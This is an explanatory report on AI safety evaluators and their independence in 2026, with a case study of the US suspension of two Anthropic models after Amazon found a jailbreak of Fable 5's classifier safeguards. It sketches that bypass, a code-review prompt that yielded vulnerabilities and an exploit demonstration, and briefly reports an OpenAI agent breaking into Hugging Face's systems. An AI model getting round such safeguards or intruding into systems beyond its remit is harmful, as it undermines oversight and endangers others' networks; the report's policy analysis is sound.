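# Keeping AI safety evaluators credible when their verdicts decide deployment

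## AI evaluation bodies and the force of their verdicts

An AI evaluation body is a public or private organisation that tests AI models or the safeguards around them and reports what it finds. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to do this testing in November 2023, and a few private testers, some charities and some businesses, emerged around the same time. For most of their short history, these bodies only gave advice. A company could read their findings, mention them in its launch documents and release the model on schedule.

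That began to change in 2026. Several American states wrote outside evaluators into law, the federal government set up a pre-release testing arrangement, and findings about a model started to affect whether and when customers could have it. A verdict is a finding that someone else uses to allow, restrict or refuse a product, and people with a stake in the product have a reason to pressure whoever gives it. Drug reviewers, air-pollution panels and credit-rating agencies have faced this pressure for decades. AI evaluators are new to it, and most of them have small budgets and depend on the companies for access.

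### What the testers do

Much of an evaluation body's work is testing models for dangerous abilities. Testers pick a harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and divide it into tasks that a model can attempt safely. For hacking, they usually give the model the tools a human intruder would have and count how many planted flaws it finds and exploits in a practice network. They can't let a model try to make a real pathogen, so for biology and chemistry they use indirect tests. They may ask the model hard questions about laboratory work, or they may run an uplift study, in which they randomly give half the volunteers the model and the other half only the open internet, then compare how far each group gets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, is taking public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift until 22 February 2027, according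 to the news list of NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

Scores from such tests can be too low or too high. A model may do badly because the tester gave it clumsy tools or too few attempts, and a better-equipped user will later get better results from it. It may do well by cheating, such as by finding the answer online, a problem common enough that CAISI's researchers have written about it on their blog. To catch these problems, somebody has to read through what the model did, which takes days that testers often lack.

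Safeguard testing is a separate job. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. Testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusals, and record how long an expert needs to find one and whether it works on many requests or only a few. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that its staff had found a jailbreak that worked on many requests in every system they had examined, though the time needed had risen from minutes to hours between two models released about six months apart. Measuring that time doesn't establish whether several hours of expert work is enough protection.

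Evaluators also review companies' risk reports, in which developers argue that their models are safe enough to use. This is closer to auditing accounts than to running an experiment. The reviewers read the argument, ask for the supporting evidence, some of it confidential, and judge whether the conclusion follows. The company's disclosures limit how thorough they can be.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should cover one version of a system, in one configuration, for stated uses, and should lapse when any of these changes. They give the example of a model that one firm uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants, where only the screening may warrant an outside evaluation. A newspaper report that shortens a verdict to "the model passed" leaves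 out most of these conditions.

### Who the evaluators are

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI, which was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the handier name. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) briefly describes the executive order behind the change, which made "super intelligence" the official federal term for AI.

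The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of what their models can do in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre's remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. The same small staff therefore both test American companies' products and help promote them. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. By then the centre had no permanent director, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

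The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems no longer appeared. NIST's list does, however, include entries on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both from the Chinese company Z.ai, and on an earlier test of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI can test these models without permission because anyone can download them, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model.

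AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is publicly funded, at roughly $80 million a year if the AP's comparison is right, and is much better equipped than CAISI. It has often tested American models before release, sometimes jointly with CAISI. Like CAISI, it works by agreement, and it has no statutory power to demand a model from a company.

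Among the private evaluators, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and it also reviews companies' risk reports. Donors fund it, and it has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their users or developers, and has combined grants with paid work for companies. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds tools for inspecting how models behave. Irregular, a venture-backed business, sells security testing to developers. Large consultancies are also entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues note that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice.

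AI evaluation bodies are funded quite differently, but they get access to models in much the same way. Outside evaluations of unreleased models happen when the company invites or commissions them, and the company sets the terms in both cases. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, but that access also depends on the companies' invitation.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how much borrowed access matters when evaluators are free to design their own tests. It separates authority over design (who decides what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computers, money and model access), and applies the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled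 the design but not the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. In the joint exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Britain, but there is no record that its staff ran any model themselves. Twelve projects, coded from public documents, are a small sample, and several were short of money for reasons unconnected with AI companies. Still, the distinction applies directly to METR or AISI, whose staff write their own tests and then run them on systems that somebody else can switch off.

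### A scale of regulatory weight

Regulatory weight is how much a verdict changes what a company can do, legally or in practice. It can be divided into three levels. At the lowest level, the verdict is advice that the company is free to ignore. At the middle level, the verdict, or the duty to obtain one, triggers further review by a government, an auditor or a board. At the highest level, the company cannot release the product without a favourable verdict.

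| Arrangement | Who judges | What the verdict changes | Weight, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency, using a classified hacking benchmark | Participating developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Trigger for review, for those who take part |
| White House accord | An internal team and an external auditor whom the company hires | A board committee is to review compliance | Advice |
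| Illinois SB 315 | Independent third-party auditors | Large frontier developers must undergo an audit every year from 2028 | None yet; trigger for review from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies that a state agency designates | Nothing compulsory: no developer has to use one | Advice |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | The developer first, then the European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can demand fixes, fine the company or restrict the model | Trigger for review, with power to halt supply |
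| China's registration of public AI services | The provider or its contractor, then the internet regulator | A service cannot lawfully open to the public without registering | Condition of release |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. One clause says the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI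 models remains hidden* (2026).

A company can stay out of the scheme on paper, but that may be harder in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" and points to the institutional machinery around it, including classified benchmarks and a government-run review window. A developer that wants federal customers, or a sympathetic hearing the next time it has a problem, has reasons to cooperate that the order doesn't mention. The suspension of two Anthropic models in the same month also showed that the order's disclaimer had not made release a purely private matter.

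The White House accord is weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027 (White House wording in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

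The states have gone further on paper, but their measures have little practical force so far. Illinois schedules its audit by calendar date, so a model could be released months before an auditor examines it. In California, SB 813 lets the state designate a private body as an independent verification organisation (IVO), recognising it as fit to check AI systems against set criteria, but Kalkar and colleagues stress that no company has to use one. An earlier Californian law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk and gives public bodies ways to check. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present that law as a way to generate evidence for later rules, and note similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

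In the European Union, the makers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These duties apply from August 2025. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also run its own evaluation and order a model off the market, but no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale.

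China does require a form of approval. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to sway public opinion has had to file a safety assessment and register with the internet regulator. The technical standard behind the assessment calls for at least 2,000 test questions across 31 kinds of risk, many of them about political and social content. Of the arrangements in the table, this one gives verdicts the most force, but it focuses much more on what a chatbot may say than on whether a model could help build a weapon. Outsiders cannot see the regulator's results, so a verdict can carry a lot of weight and still have little credibility.

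### Why weight attracts pressure

Companies have more incentive to influence verdicts that can delay a release. Suppose an adverse verdict would cost a company an amount *L*, and some effort, such as lobbying or looking for a more lenient tester, would lower the probability of that verdict by Δ*p*. The effort is worth up to Δ*p* × *L*. While verdicts are only advice, *L* is the cost of a day of bad press. Once a verdict can hold up a release, *L* is the revenue lost to the delay plus the value of any advantage competitors gain. If a delay would cost $500 million, cutting its probability by ten percentage points would justify spending up to $50 million, five times CAISI's annual budget.

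Officials and campaigners also stand to gain or lose from an evaluator's verdict. A minister who has promised an AI boom loses politically when a government laboratory fails a national champion's model, and loses more if a model the laboratory cleared does harm. Campaigners who want AI development to slow gain from a finding that a model is dangerous, and can press for one.

Giving evaluations legal force relieves one kind of pressure on evaluators. An evaluator with no legal standing depends on goodwill, and a company that dislikes its report can decline to invite it back. If the law requires evaluation, the company can't do that, or must at least find another evaluator. This is a fair argument for mandates, but they shift the pressure to the choice of evaluator, the terms of the work and the people who supervise it.

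A company that picks its own evaluator can influence the verdict before any test by picking a lenient one, and evaluators who hope for the next contract know this without being told. This arrangement, in which the judged party chooses and pays the judge, is called issuer-pays, after the bond issuers who pay agencies to rate their bonds. Kalkar and colleagues already see companies rushing to sign up "their chosen evaluators".

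A company can also limit a tester's access without refusing it outright. It can offer only the interface that customers use, through which a tester can send prompts but cannot turn off the filters or inspect the model's internal workings. It can also limit time, and some developers have reportedly set deadlines too short for any confident assessment. Both restrictions make testers more likely to underestimate the model, because drawing out its full ability takes many attempts. The company can then announce, truthfully, that outside experts looked and found little. The experts have a reason not to object, since they will need the company's cooperation to test its next model. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker on how this kind of dependence discourages unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them.

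Pressure on public bodies more often comes through their budgets or their leadership. A legislature can cut an institute's funding without mentioning the verdict it disliked, and a body that runs on $10 million a year has nothing to spare. Ministers can replace its leaders or change whom they report to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) covers a plan, reported by a news site in October 2026, to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The AP found supporters who thought the move might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and critics who feared its findings would be muted, though the move could have both effects.

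Companies can also hire evaluation bodies' staff. They pay far more, and so few people are qualified that ordinary career moves take staff between these bodies and the companies they evaluate. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* had thirteen authors and five advisers; one author has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Neither move is improper, but an evaluator who expects to make one like it has a conflict of interest that could bias their judgement long before any job offer arrives.

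Some pressure comes after the verdict. A company can sue the evaluator over trade secrets or contract terms, or sue the agency that relied on the finding, and the expense may make the defendant more cautious even if the company loses. Researchers who probe models without permission already risk legal threats, which is why some have called for a legal safe harbour. Opponents can also attack the evaluator's motives, which is cheaper than suing. They say that the evaluator is controlled by the industry, or that it belongs to a movement that wants AI stopped. Such charges are hard to answer because good testing doesn't directly address them, and occasionally they are true.

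### Four protections

Older institutions have tried four main protections against these problems. One is procedural transparency, which means publishing the questions, methods, evidence, votes, dissents and redactions behind a verdict. It is meant to stop anyone from quietly changing a finding. If a minister softens one, others can compare the versions. Transparency also gives critics something to examine besides motives. AI testers can publish less than most institutions, because releasing the questions from a bioweapons test would help people trying to build such weapons and would let developers train their models on the answers.

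Membership rules determine who may serve on an evaluation body, who appoints them, how long they serve, and on what grounds they can be removed. These rules are meant to prevent people from packing a panel, dismissing members whose verdicts are inconvenient, or letting members judge a company in which they own shares. But a rule that barred everyone with recent industry ties would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

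An evaluation body has funding independence when neither the company it judges nor a displeased official can use money to reward or punish it. People often forget the condition about officials. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. These centres take no money from the developers they would judge, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, whose benchmark they would be checking.

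Peer review is a check by qualified people who did not do the work, and it ranges from written comments to a full reanalysis of the data. It is meant to catch errors and slanted analysis, and to help defend a sound verdict against attack. Liu's main complaint about the federal scheme is that it has no such check, since the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside experts are in a position to catch a mistake. The most demanding form of review is repeating the test, which for AI requires the same model, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

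### Credibility, legitimacy and the line between science and policy

The protections defend credibility, the justified belief of outsiders, including those who dislike the result, that a verdict follows from the evidence. Legitimacy is the accepted right to make a decision that binds other people. An evaluator can easily have one without the other. A president's order gives the NSA's director the power to designate models, but outsiders cannot check the classified scores. METR publishes its methods in detail, though nobody elected it to decide how much risk a country should run.

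In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of law and science, studied the expert committees that advise American regulators on drugs, pesticides and pollution. She found that their work mixed establishing facts with deciding what to do about them, and she doubted that the two tasks could be cleanly divided between scientists and politicians. Regulators need answers by a deadline to questions that researchers would not have chosen and that lie at the limits of current knowledge, so the evidence seldom settles the matter. Advisers have to decide which studies count, how to reason from high doses in rats to low doses in people, and how much doubt to tolerate, and each choice changes who bears the consequences of a mistake. Leaving the whole question to experts hides these choices, while leaving it to courts and hearings tends to undermine the science, because a determined opponent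 can find a weakness in any study.

In her account, the committees that lasted negotiated case by case what to call science and what to call policy. Calling an answer science gave it authority, because people defer to science. She argued that the realistic aim was a "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge sound enough for scientists to accept and officials to act on, without sacrificing the people at risk by waiting for a certainty that will never come.

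The argument applies to AI testing with little change. A hacking benchmark produces a score, but deciding which score makes a model "covered" means judging how much delay a given amount of security is worth, and the official who supervises the measurement also makes that judgement. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the roles, so that legislators decide which risks call for intervention and evaluators check systems against criteria that others wrote. That seems right as a rule of conduct, but Jasanoff's cases suggest the roles will still overlap, because a phrase like "catastrophic risk" leaves the evaluator to settle a good part of its meaning. Her evidence comes from American agencies in an unusually litigious period, and a British institute that advises ministers in private may face milder versions of the problem. Even where the roles overlap, verdicts are not wholly political. An evaluator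 can still state which part of a verdict it measured and which part it chose, and outsiders can hold it to that.

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group that includes people from outside the federal government to obtain collective advice. Each committee needs a written charter, which expires after two years unless the government renews it. Its members must represent a fair balance of views, and the agency must guard against undue influence by special interests or by whoever appointed the members. A federal official attends every meeting. The committee announces its meetings in advance, opens them to the public, keeps minutes and makes its papers available, although an agency may close a session to protect classified material or trade secrets. The Act does not require peer review or protect a committee's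 budget. It does not cover CAISI's testers, because they are government employees. Nor does it cover METR or the accord's auditors when they work for or alongside a company rather than as a committee advising an agency.

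## The 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models and the US testing centre

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using, after officials learned of a way round the safeguards on one of them. The initial warning came from Amazon, and no evaluation body had publicly endorsed it when the government acted. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. By then CAISI, the government's own testing centre, had examined the safeguards, but the public has not seen its results.

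### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defending computer systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by early June, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

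Fable 5 was the public version. One of its main protections was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, because it expected that a prompt that slipped past them would then usually produce only harmless behaviour. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and several private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

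On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that the models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline*. Amazon's researchers had found a prompt that got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the prompt essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also builds its own, so it is hard to tell which outcome would benefit it.

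The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It imposed export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, complained that the letter gave no specific account of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it.

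The government used export controls rather than the voluntary review that Executive Order 14409 had set up ten days earlier. Export controls let it immediately stop a model already on the market without publishing a finding.

### The return of the models

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter seen by Bloomberg's reporters that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners". The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for users the government had approved, while Fable stayed off. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials.

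The same week, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Officials cited security concerns, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, and OpenAI complied.

Commerce withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would block a new one.

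Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside them, and supply computing power for their tests. CAISI has little money, so this support would help the centre but also make it more dependent on a company it judges. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle, whatever it thought of the evidence. It had recently filed for a stock-market listing, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed the listing.

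### Did the bypass justify a recall?

The administration made its case mostly through unnamed officials, who told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," one said. A source familiar with the administration's thinking added that Anthropic first dismissed Amazon's report and refused to act. Trust was already low, and the White House said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had withdrawn that access without being threatened, and denied that the company had refused to deal with Amazon's report.

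Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June executive order. That charge is hard to assess, because the order made participation voluntary and its detailed framework did not yet exist. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. If it did, outsiders can't examine that verdict, just as they can't examine the recall or the clearance.

Officials could have made a better argument for caution than the ones they gave. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and Fable ran on the same underlying model. Two days after launch, someone had a working bypass for part of Fable's protection. Officials could not know whether the same method would soon allow something worse, and attackers could have been using it while officials waited to find out.

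Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. It gave the same task to other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks of this kind, and that recalling models over them would halt all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

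This comparison is the most concrete technical evidence published about the recall, and it came from the company with the most to lose. It is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, but weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might have got by building on their method. To judge that, a tester would have to try variations on the method and record how much each one got out of the model.

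Specialist reporting mostly supports Anthropic on the narrower point. *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, from the security news site CyberScoop, called it an "oddity" of the decision that the abilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Some security professionals had complained that Fable's filters were too strict and blocked routine defensive work. But these are judgements about the reported results, and no independent security team is on record as having repeated Amazon's test on Fable and published the results. Anthropic did enlist an outside cybersecurity expert, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. The expert's politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak works, but they gave officials a reason to discount what the expert said.

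Policy critics objected more to how the government had acted. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and pointed out that the same bureau allowed the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the recall "baffling" for much the same reason. The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for frightening officials. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties.

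There was no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first two. A common scale would give officials and companies specific criteria to debate, but most of the people drafting this one work for companies whose products it would grade.

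### CAISI's unpublished verdict

The public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable from one sentence in Anthropic's announcement of 30 June. The company wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI appears to have made no public statement, and NIST's list of the centre's news and publications has no entry on Fable 5. Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which confirms a review took place but doesn't describe its findings.

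CAISI's researchers probably did say something of the kind, because Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by inventing the judgement while Commerce could still reimpose the controls. But outsiders can't tell how long the researchers tested, what methods they used, whether they tried variations on Amazon's technique, or what reservations they had. If they thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too, their verdict is as much evidence against the recall as it is for the return. Anthropic may also have shortened a more guarded opinion. A two-page summary from CAISI would have settled these questions without helping attackers.

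CAISI may not have been free to publish one. On 9 June, the day Fable launched, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman responded with a general remark about agencies working together and did not deny the report. The AP later found that the centre had stopped publishing research, which is consistent with the reported pause.

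Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that its findings help American developers and expose weaknesses in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI had also removed documents on its testing agreements with companies.

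Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI published a joint evaluation in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Other reports on Chinese models followed over the next few months, though Khanna complained that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship. CAISI publishes weaknesses in models from America's main rival, while the public learns its judgement of an American model from the company that made it. Even if its evaluations of Chinese models are all accurate, a sceptical reader in Beijing or Brussels has no CAISI reports on American models to compare them with.

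### Two directors in three months

The centre's leadership was unstable throughout this period. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Khanna and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* both put his tenure at four days. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that the department had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

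The department described his departure differently. In Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), unnamed sources said that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". The two accounts differ over whether Burns had really started the job, but not over the motive, because the department gave none.

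A past job at a company under evaluation is a legitimate concern. A director who held shares in Anthropic or expected to return there would have a conflict of interest, and a rule could have required him to sell the shares or kept him out of decisions about the company. No account of the episode mentions such a rule, or any public standard for when past employment disqualifies a candidate. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because his former employer was out of favour, and his successors have reason to worry about how the White House will view their findings on particular companies. The mass dismissal of federal vaccine advisers a year earlier had already given many other experts the same worry.

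Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary. But the department had announced Fall as the centre's next director in April, and its statement to Mitchell did not mention a short stay. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head while still running the agency.

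Two sources told Transformer that CAISI kept testing frontier models as before, with a small staff that has a strong technical reputation. But no company or federal agency is legally required to act on its findings. The White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST.

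### A secret benchmark and a withheld framework

Executive Order 14409 moved the most consequential testing elsewhere. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". The NSA's director helps set the threshold, applies it, and decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Having one person in all three roles has prompted proposals to give one of them to somebody else.

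The NSA is likely to dominate in practice. CISA might have provided some balance, but the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. A realistic hacking test may contain working attacks or reveal which weaknesses American intelligence knows about. If the threshold were published, foreign governments would learn how capable a model must be to worry the NSA, and developers who saw the questions could train their models to score just below the threshold. Even Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish, supported the NSA's role and warned of adversaries stealing American technology.

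Secrecy also hides mistakes, because a developer who sees only the result can't tell whether poor testing made the score misleading. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that such decisions are hard to contest, and that the order gives them to an agency whose culture is built around secrecy. Outside experts with security clearances could review the tests without exposing them, but the order does not provide for this.

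The case for secrecy is much weaker for the August framework, which the order does not classify. A White House official nevertheless told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials had let selected companies comment on a draft, then presented the final version at a meeting on 4 August where nobody could scan or photograph it. Attendees have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

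Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that weren't invited could not learn how the scheme worked, and that some in the industry feared these companies would stay out of it as a result. That would defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme. The administration also did not explain how it would choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model early, which can be a commercial advantage as well as a security measure. The Federation of American Scientists paper by Mingyan Liu calls for published criteria, which would reveal nothing about hacking techniques.

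The final framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, which drew criticism after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### The dispute over Britain's early access

The UK's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

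On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this policy for "every new frontier model". If the policy existed in June, it did not stop AISI from testing Fable before its launch. The request also covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

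A government that fears its own networks are vulnerable can reasonably want to test models at home first. But a second laboratory is most useful while a release can still be changed. AISI is one of the few bodies able to catch an error in a classified American assessment, and it has little time to do so if it receives a model only after the Americans have finished and the company wants to launch the next day.

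In October the administration again allowed American developers to share unreleased models with AISI, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and argue that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access.

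AISI is publicly funded, and neither Anthropic nor the White House can cut its budget, but a request from a foreign government still interrupted its work. Even if Parliament gave the institute the power to demand models, an American company might have to choose between obeying a British demand and obeying an American export control. AISI can still examine models that anyone can download, as it did with Kimi K3, but these do not include the strongest American models.

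## Evaluators working inside AI companies

The dispute over AISI's access was largely about how early it could test a finished model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators employee-like access. These evaluators would start much earlier and would also examine how a company trains, monitors and uses its models.

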